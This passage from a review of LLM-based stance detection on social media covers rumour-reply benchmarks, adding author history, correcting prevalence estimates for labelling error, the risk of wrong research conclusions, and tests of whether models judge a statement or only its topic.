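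A post with an image may have no text at all. In *MMDS-Bench*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) collected 3,482 pairs of posts and replies from X in which both messages contain an image, such as a screenshot or a meme. In 38% of the pairs, the reply has no text. A text-only classifier would have nothing to judge in these replies, and it can't get the reply's stance from the original post. Li and colleagues had a related problem with the rumour replies in *SCRum-9*, so they gave annotators a separate option for replies that referred only to an image or video in the original tweet.

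Ding and colleagues gave 12 models both messages with their images. The seven labels were *agree* (supports), *disagree* (refutes) and five varieties of *neither*, including one for replies that people couldn't classify. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate at 80%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 at 72%. Annotators also marked five possible difficulties in each pair:

- an image that is hard to interpret or to relate to the text
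- an original post with no clear point
- a sarcastic or otherwise non-literal reply
- a connection between the messages that takes several steps to work out
- more than one label that fits.

The 12 models averaged 76% accuracy on pairs with none of these difficulties and 26% on the 58 pairs with all five. The last difficulty makes the gold label uncertain, so not all of the drop reflects worse judgement.

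The models were bad at recognising undecidable replies. They chose *disagree* for 59% of the replies that people couldn't classify and for 40% of the replies that agreed. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, tended to label SemEval's hardest tweets *none*. A team therefore can't assume that posts with too little information will all be labelled *neither*, because the label depends on the model, the data and the label options.

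In a separate test on 800 of the pairs, the models had to explain each message before choosing a label. Three other models graded the explanations from 1 to 5. Even when the label was wrong, the explanations averaged 4.5 for the post and 4.2 for the reply, but only 2.2 for how the reply related to the post. The third score is low partly because the graders were given the correct label. The first two scores are more informative, and suggest that the models often had the information they needed and interpreted it correctly but still chose the wrong label.

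### Adding the author's earlier posts

Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* that the post "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!" could come from a supporter or a critic of the tax cut. Most readers would guess a critic, since supporters seldom say a tax cut is for the rich, but the writer's earlier posts could confirm or correct that guess.

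Sucu and colleagues had language models summarise the earlier posts of users on a US political forum. They then asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 whether the author of a new post was on the left or the right, with and without the summary. Accuracy ranged from 34.0% to 42.5% without the summary and from 53.5% to 74.0% with it. The summary improved each model's accuracy by between 17.5 and 38.5 percentage points.

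These gains look larger than they are. The test had two possible answers and a roughly balanced set of posts, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. The models scored oddly far below that without summaries, and between 4 and 24 points above it with them. Each summary also included a guess at the user's political leaning, which a model could copy without reading the new post. The gold label was the side that users had declared for themselves, not the stance of the post.

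Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, because their gold labels describe the tweet. They added up to ten other tweets by the same author, the ones most similar to the tweet being classified, to a zero-shot prompt and averaged the results over four open models.

| Tweets about | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|
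| Covid-19 measures and officials | +4.45 |
| SemEval-2016 targets | −0.03 |
| Company mergers | −3.20 |

The merger tweets are the closest of the three to rumours, since they support or refute the idea that a particular deal will happen, and the extra tweets made the results on them worse. The averages also combine many changes in both directions. With GPT-OSS-20B on the SemEval tweets, adding the author's other tweets corrected 16% of the labels and made another 12% wrong. On the Covid-19 tweets, more than 90% of the newly wrong answers across the models were *favour* or *against*. Given other tweets that showed the author's opinions, the models tended to assign an opinion to the target tweet even when it expressed none.

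An author's history is often unavailable. Beck and colleagues could retrieve the author's details for only about a fifth of the tweets in the three datasets, because the rest had been deleted or came from suspended or private accounts. They also point out that people who post publicly haven't agreed to have their political views inferred.

### What the post expresses and what its author believes

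A more basic objection to using an author's history is that Burnham defines stance detection as covering only what a text expresses. If a user who has often spread vaccine rumours writes "Has anyone actually checked this Bluetooth story?", the history makes it more likely that the user believes the story, but the post is still a question. Labelling it *supports* would be a guess about the user's beliefs, not a judgement of what the post expresses.

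Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, argue instead that stance fundamentally belongs to the user, and that researchers label single messages mainly because information about users is hard to obtain. On this view, earlier posts, values and personality traits are legitimate evidence. But the paper also distinguishes message-level stance, which resembles a public statement, from user-level stance, which resembles a private attitude. That concedes much of the objection, since a method for finding one isn't necessarily a method for finding the other.

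Survey answers suggest that the opinions people post sometimes differ from the ones they hold. Participants in the *Silence and Noise* (2026) survey on average confirmed a gap between their private beliefs and the opinions they express on social media, and 29% said they amplify their true opinions there. Joseph and colleagues found such a gap for Trump as well as for masks and vaccines. With neutral answers excluded, about a quarter of the users whose tweets looked anti-Trump had given a pro-Trump answer when surveyed.

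Earlier posts can also be out of date. Most of the vaccine tweets that Joseph and colleagues examined were about people getting vaccinated, and some of those people had been reluctant when they answered the survey. A profile built from their earlier posts might have led a model to misread a sincere tweet as sarcasm. Even an unchanged opinion can be hard to infer from a profile. For example, some parents who complained about teaching their children at home during lockdown still supported the lockdown.

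For tracking a rumour, there is more reason to include the thread in the prompt than the author's history. Other users see the post beneath the message it answers, so the thread is part of what the post conveys to them, but few will have read the author's last fifty posts. A researcher who wants to know how many people believe the rumour has more reason to use the history, but then needs gold labels for beliefs, such as survey answers.

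Annotators should see the same context as the model. *ConStance* (2017) reports that annotators judging whether a Twitter user supported Trump or Clinton gave significantly different labels to the same user depending on what context they saw. If annotators read the whole thread and the model gets only the reply, the model's score will partly reflect the context missing from its prompt.

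## The case for treating the labels as measurements with error

Prompting, training and extra context can all reduce labelling errors but not eliminate them. Some researchers therefore treat a model as a measuring instrument, like a medical test. They consider its labels usable only once someone knows how often it errs on the posts at hand, and in which direction. A published score can't provide this information, because error rates change from one collection to the next. For example, BERTweet identified a much smaller share of the supporting replies when Li moved it from RumourEval to the Irish rumours.

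### From labels to a count

Suppose a search returns 10,000 posts about the Bluetooth rumour, and 500 of them, or 5%, support it. A model identifies 80% of the supporting posts (its sensitivity) and correctly labels 95% of the rest as not supporting the rumour (its specificity).

| | Model: supports | Model: doesn't support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Doesn't support | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
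| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts support a rumour, and that a model misses 20% of those posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The model's accuracy is 94%, but it flags 875 posts, or 8.75% of the total, when the true share is 5%. Only 46% of the flags are correct. The model makes 475 wrong flags and only 100 misses because posts that don't support the rumour outnumber those that do by 19 to 1.

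A team that knows both rates can correct the total. The observed share consists of the supporting posts that the model found and the other posts that it wrongly flagged:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 0.05, the correct 5%.

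When support is rare, the estimated true share depends heavily on the specificity. Using a specificity of 93% instead of 95% gives an estimate of 2.4%, and using 97% gives 7.5%. To know the specificity to within two points, the team needs human labels for about 450 posts that don't support the rumour. The same method works for three labels, but it needs a table showing how often the model gives each label to posts that really support the rumour, refute it or do neither.

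### Equal groups that appear to differ

Researchers are often less interested in a total than in a comparison, such as whether a rumour has more support on one platform than on another. If the model's error rates are the same on both platforms, its errors won't create a false difference on average, but they will shrink any real one. With the rates above, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 7.5.

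Unequal error rates can make two platforms appear to differ when support is the same on both. Suppose that on each platform 10% of posts support the rumour and the model's specificity is 95%. The model finds 90% of the supporting posts on the first platform but only 70% on the second, perhaps because people there joke more. It would label 13.5% of all posts as supporting on the first platform and 11.5% on the second.

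- First platform: 0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%
- Second platform: 0.70 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 11.5%

With about 2,100 posts from each platform, this difference would be statistically significant in a standard test. Collecting more posts would only make the false result look more certain. Fang and colleagues recommend drawing human labels from every subgroup that a study will compare. Doing so here would reveal the gap between 90% and 70%. A later section covers whether differences in dialect or politics produce such gaps.

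*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated this problem with 10,000 medical records and three imaginary annotators. Each annotator marked which patients had a bad reaction, and the goal was to estimate how much a new drug raised the risk of one. The true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
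| Misses more reactions to the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more reactions to the old drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator's labels gave the picture of the drug's safety that was closest to the truth. The other two annotators were almost equally accurate, but one's labels made the drug look much safer than it was and the other's made it look more dangerous.

Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from language models. In a trial of a reading programme in US primary schools, human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44 on pupils' writing. Scores from all eight models also showed a benefit, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, gpt-oss-120B, didn't give the estimate closest to 0.44. In a study of how Russian state television assigns credit and blame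 for economic news, labels from some models reproduced the original finding that officials get credit for good news, while labels from others suggested that officials get blamed for bad news.

### A test on 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and collected 13 million labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts per task. They also wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One is that tweets containing the word "Trump" are more likely than others to present content moderation as a problem.

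They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and then again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that they did, or reversed its direction. For GPT-4o, the best model, the results were:

- a false difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none
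- a missed difference in 32% of the comparisons where they showed one
- a reversed difference in another 4% of those.

The overall risk, which gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a difference, was 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models. Labels assigned at random would have given 53%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was within 10% of the estimate from human labels only 2.7% of the time.

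Two of the 37 tasks were about stance. One judged excerpts from news articles against a full statement, that climate change or global warming "is a serious concern". The other used Gilardi and colleagues' tweets about repealing Section 230. GPT-4o's risk was 23% on the first and 25% on the second, both somewhat below its average. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini's risk was 17% and 28%. Each figure rests on only 25 hypotheses. These compared texts by keyword, by length or at random, and none used the datasets' own information about who wrote a text or when, so they may not represent the questions a rumour researcher would ask.

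Baumann and colleagues also measured how often someone could get a desired result by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant result. This is less surprising than it sounds, because each task had roughly a hundred combinations, any of which could produce a false positive by chance. The share was still 69.7% with only the seven best models, which is more worrying because a reviewer would see nothing odd in a study that used one of them. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt before they see any results and report every combination they try.

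They also found that two features of the prompt, whether it was detailed and whether it included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. But the statistical model explained only 15% of the variation, and it counted accuracy separately, so any benefit from a prompt that improved accuracy was attributed to accuracy. On average, the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than ten points of F1. Prompt wording therefore affects accuracy, but improving it doesn't eliminate the risk of a wrong conclusion.

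The 31% probably overstates how often using the models' labels would be seriously misleading. Results with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 may be almost identical, but only the first counts as significant. When Baumann and colleagues compared the estimates directly, GPT-4o's differed significantly from the human ones in 61% of the cases they had counted as wrong. In the other 39%, the two estimates may have been similar but fallen on opposite sides of the threshold. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which human annotators disagreed, and a real study has to label those too.

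### Newer models and posts without a true label

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models may do better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the newest, on tasks from 14 political science studies. They also labelled 100 texts per study themselves, using the same instructions as the models and without discussing difficult cases.

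On the seven tasks where the authors agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and the models' agreement with them was between 0.47 and 0.64, leaving out the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, the authors' alpha fell to 0.28 and the models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The texts that divided the authors also divided the models. When two authors agreed on a text, the models matched the third 81% to 89% of the time, but when the two disagreed, the match rate fell to about 65%.

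Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a human label, because some texts have no single right label. This conflicts with the arithmetic above, which assumes that exactly 500 posts support the rumour. They suggest reporting a range. If 600 of the 10,000 posts are ambiguous and the model flags 300 of those, the lower limit counts all 600 as not supporting the rumour, which leaves 875 − 300 = 575 posts, or 5.75%. The upper limit counts all 600 as supporting it, which gives 575 + 600 = 1,175 posts, or 11.75%. In its basic form, the method assumes that the labels on all the other posts are correct, so it doesn't account for ordinary errors.

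The first recommended remedy is clearer instructions. On a task of judging whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, revised instructions raised agreement among the human annotators from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level.

These results make it harder to justify treating one person's label as the truth. They don't show that newer models lead to the right conclusions, because Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement and didn't rerun the studies. A model can agree with humans as often as they agree with each other and still make more of its errors in one group, as in the two-platform example. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the human benchmark was low, since a trained team would normally practise together and settle its differences first. None of the 14 tasks asked for a post's stance towards a statement.

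### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Researchers can correct an estimate without knowing why a model errs if people label a random sample of the same posts. In the example of 10,000 posts, suppose the team draws 400 at random, so each stands for 25. A sample that exactly mirrored the collection would contain 20 supporting posts, of which the model missed four, and 380 others, of which it wrongly flagged 19. The model would therefore have counted 15 too many supporting posts in the sample. Multiplying by 25 gives an overcount of 375 for the whole collection, and subtracting this from the model's count of 875 gives a corrected count of 500.

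This simple correction is right on average but not very precise. Its margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, slightly worse than the 2.1 points the team would get from the 400 human labels alone, because it relies fully on a model that makes so many false flags.

Design-based supervised learning avoids this by giving the model's labels only as much weight as they deserve. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced it for the kind of regression that social scientists run after labelling. The method has three steps:

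1. People label a sample in which every post had a known chance of selection, above zero.
2. A second model learns from the sample to predict the human label from the language model's label and anything else known about the post. Here it would learn that a flagged post has a 46% chance of supporting the rumour and an unflagged one about 1%.
3. For each post that people labelled, the method takes the difference between the human label and the prediction, divides it by the post's chance of selection and adds it to the prediction. The results replace the labels in the regression.

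In the example, this reduces the margin of error to about 1.7 points, as good as 600 human labels would give on their own.

The method works because each post has a known chance of being selected for checking. A team that checks only the flagged posts can find the 475 false flags but not the 100 supporting posts that the model missed. The correction applies only to the collection that the sample came from, so a team that monitors new posts every week has to keep sampling them.

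Even mostly accurate labels can make a result look more certain than it is if the analysis doesn't correct for labeling errors. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Confidence-driven inference uses a language model's confidence in its labels to choose which posts people label. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) ask the model how likely each of its labels is to be right, then send people more of the posts on which it is probably wrong. A post with a 20% chance of selection counts five times in the correction and one with a 2% chance counts fifty times, so oversampling difficult posts doesn't distort the result. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much weight the model's labels get. If those labels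 are useless, the setting falls to 0 and only the human labels count.

The method is a safer way to use confidence than discarding the labels a model is unsure about, a step that made the central bank estimate described earlier less accurate. If the stated confidence is unreliable, the team wastes some of its human labels, but the estimate is still right on average. Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on politeness, political bias and stance, and each time it needed at least 25% fewer human labels for the same precision.

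### What a hundred human labels can do

Both methods protect mainly against false findings, and they miss more real ones as a result. Baumann and colleagues tried them on their own tasks with between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Using the model's labels without a correction, or mixing human labels in with them, showed a difference in 30% to 38% of the comparisons where none existed. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced this to about the intended 5%. But the corrections raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing the labels.

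Using 100 human labels and no model gave false differences about 10% of the time. Baumann and colleagues present this as a win over 100,000 model labels, but the rate is low partly because a sample that small seldom shows a significant difference. Random labels gave false differences only 8% of the time, and they missed 93% of the real ones. If support were 10% on one platform and 20% on another, a researcher with 50 posts from each would detect the difference less than a third of the time.

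With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used the models. This seems to conflict with the guarantee from Gligorić and colleagues that adding a model's labels can't make an estimate less precise. One likely reason is that the guarantee holds for large samples, whereas Baumann and colleagues often had few examples of a label and had to adjust the methods' settings to get an answer at all. They also measured whether a result crossed the significance threshold, while Gligorić and colleagues measured precision.

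At the price Li and colleagues paid for the labels in *SCRum-9*, 100 human labels cost about $110 and 1,000 about $1,100. For a study with one main comparison, the larger sample seems well worth buying, whether or not a model labels the rest. A study that follows fifty rumours can't afford 1,000 labels for each, and is more likely to need the corrections. Fang and colleagues advise setting the required level of agreement before labelling starts, based on what the study has to detect, so that nobody can decide afterwards that the result was good enough.

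### Decisions about single posts and people

Correcting a total doesn't correct the individual labels. Even when the formula returns the right answer of 5%, the 475 wrongly flagged posts are still on the list, and nothing shows which ones they are. Egami and colleagues therefore distinguish explaining patterns in a collection, the purpose of their method, from classifying individual documents.

When fewer posts support the statement, a smaller share of the posts flagged as supportive actually are. The table shows this for 10,000 posts and a model with a fixed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%.

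| Posts that support the rumour | Posts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 80% |
| 5% | 875 | 46% |
| 1% | 575 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 508 | 1.6% |

How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged post. The labels are useful to a fact-checker looking for copies of the rumour, who can read 875 posts instead of 10,000 and still find 80% of the copies. But a platform that automatically removed the same 875 posts would delete 475 that didn't support the rumour, possibly including some that debunked it.

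PROMPT, a European research project, uses language models to help journalists spot disinformation early. Hul (2025), in *Testing Large Language Models (LLMs) for disinformation analysis*, describes how the models label posts in eight languages without training examples. They assign each post to a narrative about the war in Ukraine, European elections or LGBTQI+ rights, and fill in more than 20 other fields, such as irony and emotion. Hul reports that the same post sometimes received different labels, so the team compares several models' votes with its own checks and concentrates on the cases where errors are most likely, such as posts in less common languages.

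Hul gives no error rates, and these checks would not be enough to calculate them. Checking where errors are likely is a good way to find them, but it doesn't show how common they are elsewhere, and several models can give the same wrong label. The test posts also came from EUvsDisinfo, a database of pro-Kremlin disinformation. Such posts can show how often the models detect a false narrative, but not how often they would wrongly flag an ordinary post, and this second rate matters most when disinformation is rare. Because journalists review the results, a false flag mainly wastes their time.

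Wrong labels do much more harm when a government acts on them. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and revoke the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas or other groups the US lists as terrorist organisations. In October 2025, three US labour unions sued over the government's monitoring of visa holders' posts, arguing that it punished people for their opinions and frightened others into silence. The Axios report didn't give an error rate or name the software, which may not have used a language model.

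False flags affect a larger share of people than of posts, because each person has many posts and one false flag may be enough to draw attention. If someone has written 100 posts, none of which supports the group in question, and the model wrongly flags 5% of such posts, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Even if the model wrongly flags only one post in a thousand, the chance is 9.5%, so about 950 of 10,000 such people would have a flagged post.

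That calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a model that misreads someone's irony once will probably do so again. Such errors would affect fewer people, but each person would have several flagged posts, which an official could easily mistake for stronger evidence.

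## Whether models judge the statement itself or only its topic

A model could repeatedly make the mistake of labelling posts by their topic and tone while ignoring what the statement says. It would then count an angry post about Covid vaccines as support for any rumour against them, whether about Bluetooth, infertility or microchips. The model could still score well on a test in which most of the angry posts do support the rumour they are paired with.

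Changing the statement while keeping the post the same would expose this. Take the invented post "It's true, everyone who has had the jab shows up as a Bluetooth device":

| Change | Statement | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. | supports |
| Negate it | Vaccinated people do not emit Bluetooth signals. | refutes |
| Swap it | Vaccinated people become magnetic. | neither |
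| Narrow it | Vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals because the vaccine contains a microchip. | neither |

A model that relies only on topic and tone will give all four the same label. Another test is to remove the statement, because a model that does just as well without it can't have been using it.

### Removing the statement

In *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, Li and Scarton (2023) first tested whether people could infer a reply's stance without seeing its target. Two annotators labelled the stance of Twitter replies from RumourEval 2019 without seeing the tweet that had started the rumour, and noted whether they needed that tweet to infer the stance. A reply counted as understandable on its own only if their label was also correct.

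| Gold label | Understandable alone, validation set | Understandable alone, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 51% | 72% |
| Query | 40% | 30% |
| Support | 29% | 13% |
| Comment (50 from each set) | 0% | 0% |

Many denials, such as "Fake news" or "This is false", could apply to any rumour. Queries often look like requests for evidence, but the annotators couldn't classify replies such as "blood clot?" or "WHAT?". The supporting replies that made sense on their own were mostly retweets and quotations, which include their context. The percentages are rough, since the two annotators agreed on only 72.5% of the replies (a kappa of 0.565).

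The trained models of the time barely used the rumour. BERTweet scored a weighted F2 of 0.477 when trained on the replies alone and 0.435 when it also received the rumour. Four older systems that read the whole conversation scored between 0.150 and 0.371. Li and Scarton then tested the version of BERTweet that received the rumour by replacing the rumour with a tweet about a different one. On replies that people couldn't understand on their own, 83% of the model's *deny* labels and 54% of its *support* labels stayed the same.

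Li and Scarton also tested a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from 2023, without training it for the task. Its overall score rose from 0.256 without the rumour to 0.419 with it. The F2 scores for the two most useful labels were:

| Replies | Label | Without the rumour | With the rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable alone | deny | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Understandable alone | support | 0.42 | 0.68 |
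| Need the rumour | deny | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Need the rumour | support | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The prompted model clearly depended on the rumour more than BERTweet did, but its score of only 0.09 in the first row is odd, because people recognised those denials without the rumour. The model was asked for a stance towards something missing from the prompt, which may explain the low score. The same problem may affect Lee and colleagues' prompt without the claim. I would put more weight on the 0.23, LLaMA's score on denials that made sense only in relation to the rumour. It recognised them poorly even with the rumour in the prompt.

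### Denials and queries on RumourEval

A single score for *deny* can therefore be misleading. Nearly three quarters of the denials in the RumourEval 2019 test set are the blunt kind that were easy for LLaMA to classify, and the same model would score lower on a collection with fewer of them.

The GPT models' results on RumourEval are even less detailed. *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* (Shehata, Cohen and Clarke, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 2017 test set, giving them the rumour tweet, the reply and a definition of each label. It tested them once with all four labels and once without "comment".

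| Labels | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| support, deny, query, comment | 62.0% | 58.0% | 74.1% |
| support, deny, query | 65.0% | 77.4% | 39.1% |

With all four labels, both models did worse than a program that always answers *comment*. About 74% of the replies are comments, so GPT-4 must have mislabeled at least a fifth of the comments, even if it got every other reply wrong. GPT-4 did much better when it only had to tell support, denial and questions apart. Similarly, nearly all of GPT-5.6's errors on ZS-CSD involved *neutral*.

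Shehata and colleagues rank the 77.4% result third among the 2017 systems, but those systems also had to handle the comments, so the ranking isn't fair. A temperature of 0.8 also made the answers partly random.

Neither paper gives a separate zero-shot score for queries, and Shehata and colleagues give none for denials either. Results on other data give little reason to think models classify denials well. GPT-4's lowest F1 in *FACT-GPT* was for contradictions, and Llama-3-8B chose *deny* too often on the Irish rumours.

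### Negating the question

In *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL* (2024), Aiyappa, Senthilmani and colleagues tested how well Flan-T5, the 2022 model that did well on tweets about politicians, handles negation. The model read a tweet and then a sentence about it, such as "The statement is in favor of Hillary Clinton", and answered *true*, *false* or *neutral*. Other versions of the sentence replaced "in favor of" with "against", "not in favor of" or "not against". A perfectly logical model would do equally well on all versions, because the answer to one determines the answers to the others.

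Each version came with nine paraphrases of the instructions. These are the average scores over the nine, using F1 for *favour* and *against* only:

| Sentence | Atheism (SemEval) | Clinton (SemEval) | Trump (P-Stance) | Biden (P-Stance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in favour of | 74.7 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 78.4 |
| against | 64.4 | 66.1 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
| not in favour of | 65.7 | 70.8 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| not against | 42.5 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 79.6 |

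Some of the drop on SemEval may come from the scoring. A neutral tweet is literally not in favour of Clinton, so *true* is a reasonable answer, but the scoring counts that answer as opposition. P-Stance has no neutral tweets, and there "not in favour of" did about as well as the plain version or better. The scoring of neutral tweets therefore can't explain the 19-point drop for "not against" on the P-Stance tweets about Trump. The model evidently handled that wording poorly there, though it handled it adequately on tweets about Biden.

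"Climate Change is a Real Concern" was the only target that was a full sentence. "In favour of" and "against" scored almost the same on it, 73.1 and 72.9, while the two negated versions scored in the low sixties. But only 11 of the 169 test tweets opposed the statement, and those 11 determine half of each score.

Aiyappa and colleagues also found a bias towards positive answers. When they ran the prompts without any tweet, the model tended towards *positive*, *favor* or *true*, depending on the options. Such a bias produces too many *favor* labels when the question is whether a tweet is in favour, and too many *against* labels when the question is whether it is against.

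One way to correct this bias is to divide each answer's probability with the tweet by its probability without it. Suppose the probabilities of *true*, *false* and *neutral* are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 with the tweet, and 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 without it. The ratios are 0.83, 1.60 and 0.67, so the answer changes from *true* to *false*. On the P-Stance tweets about Trump, the correction raised the score for "not against" from 62.9 to 68.2, so the bias accounts for only part of the drop. On SemEval, it generally made results worse, for reasons that Aiyappa and colleagues could only partly explain.

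This experiment negated the question about the tweet but never the target. It shows that the wording of a question could cause errors in an older model. It does not show that the model ignored the statement's meaning, or whether current models have the same problem.

### Full statements and noun phrases

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (October 2026) compares current models. Its Chinese test set pairs 17 noun phrases with 967 messages and 28 full statements with 1,617. The table shows each model's macro-F1 separately for noun phrases and full statements. The last column shows how many times the model confused support with opposition across both.

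| Model | Noun phrases | Full statements | Gap | Support and opposition confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 7.3 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 6.1 | 101 |
| Jev | 63.5 | 55.3 | 8.2 | 373 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6 | 54.1 | 7.5 | 275 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.8 | 48.6 | 12.2 | 462 |

The paper suggests that statements are harder because they often contain negations or qualifying conditions. This is plausible but untested. The paper doesn't, for example, compare statements with and without a negation. The two sets also differ in their targets and messages. With only 17 targets in one set and 28 in the other, a few unusually difficult ones could account for much of the gap. The statements may also have attracted more neutral messages, on which GPT-5.6 performed worst.

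A fairer test would have models judge the same messages against both a topic, such as "electric cars", and a statement, such as "Electric cars are cheaper to run than petrol cars". In the dataset from *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection*, annotators chose one or two targets for each conversation. If some conversations have one target of each kind, the dataset may already allow part of this comparison.

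The last column is better evidence that GPT-5.6 uses the statement itself. A model that judged only the topic would often reverse the label when a statement criticises its own topic, because someone who dislikes the topic agrees with the statement. GPT-5.6 reversed only 35 labels. Even if all of them involved full statements, they would affect only about 2% of the messages paired with full statements. Unless very few of the 28 statements criticise their topic, GPT-5.6 must be using their content. Qwen3.8-Flash reversed 462 labels and also had the largest gap, as expected of a model that fails to use the statement, although other mistakes could produce the same pattern.

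### Near misses

A model can get the direction of a statement right and still accept a post about something slightly different. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checked claims in 20 languages. A search program had picked claims that resembled each post, but human annotators judged only 16% of the pairs relevant. To be relevant, a claim had to be implied by the post and potentially useful for checking it. The task requires a model to distinguish a matching claim from one that is merely similar, though it isn't quite stance classification.

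Seven open models from 2024 were tested on this task. Given a task description but no examples, Qwen2.5 72B missed only 2% of the relevant claims but accepted 36% of the irrelevant ones. In 1,000 typical pairs, it would accept about 157 relevant claims and 302 irrelevant ones, so two thirds of its matches would be wrong. Command R+ was stricter, accepting 9% of the irrelevant claims and missing 21% of the relevant ones, so about 37% of its matches would be wrong.

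Vykopal and colleagues then read 420 wrong answers in which the models had written out their reasoning. In about 65% of them, the model had accepted a claim because it shared a topic with the post. One post said that a nurse had died after her vaccination and that vaccines are made to kill. The claim was that the spike proteins in Covid-19 vaccines are toxic. Mistral 7B wrote that the post didn't mention spike proteins, but accepted the claim anyway because both were about vaccine safety.

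Llama 3.1 70B made a similar mistake with a post claiming that only nine of 75 vaccinated residents of a retirement home were still alive. The reference statement was about the share of hospital patients who had been vaccinated. The model's explanation correctly distinguished deaths from hospital admissions, but its answer was still yes because both texts questioned whether the vaccine worked.

Some tests can't detect whether a model is judging only the topic, because their mismatched pairs are too easy to reject. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025), in *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching*, paired 500 tweets with the right fact-checked claim and 500 with a claim taken from another pair. Without examples, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral 7B scored F1 between 86 and 91 when asked whether the two texts referred to the same event, and between 71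 and 80 when asked whether one could be inferred from the other. The models scored higher on the looser question because recognising the subject is usually enough to reject a claim from an unrelated pair.

That question also suited the task better. Two claims match if the same fact-check would settle both, so Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga count "the sky is blue" and "the sky is red" as a match, even though someone who posts the first is refuting the second. A match therefore shows that a post is worth comparing with a statement, but not whether the post supports or refutes it.

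### Narrow posts, compound statements and changing facts

Whether a near miss counts as support depends partly on which text is more specific. A post about one vaccine can support a statement about vaccines in general, but the reverse doesn't hold. For refutations, the direction changes:

| Post | Statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Pfizer jab makes people emit Bluetooth signals. | Some Covid vaccines make people emit Bluetooth signals. | supports |
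| Some Covid vaccines make people emit Bluetooth signals. | The Pfizer jab makes people emit Bluetooth signals. | neither |
| No Covid vaccine makes anyone emit Bluetooth signals. | The Pfizer jab makes people emit Bluetooth signals. | refutes |
| The Pfizer jab doesn't make anyone emit Bluetooth signals. | Some Covid vaccines make people emit Bluetooth signals. | neither |

A post supports a statement if it commits its author to that statement, however broad the post's subject is. A post about *every* Covid vaccine would therefore support the statement about Pfizer. The post about the nurse doesn't support the claim about spike proteins, because it doesn't say why the vaccine kills, though its author may well believe that they are toxic. A post saying that the spike proteins are toxic would support the broader statement that the vaccines are harmful.

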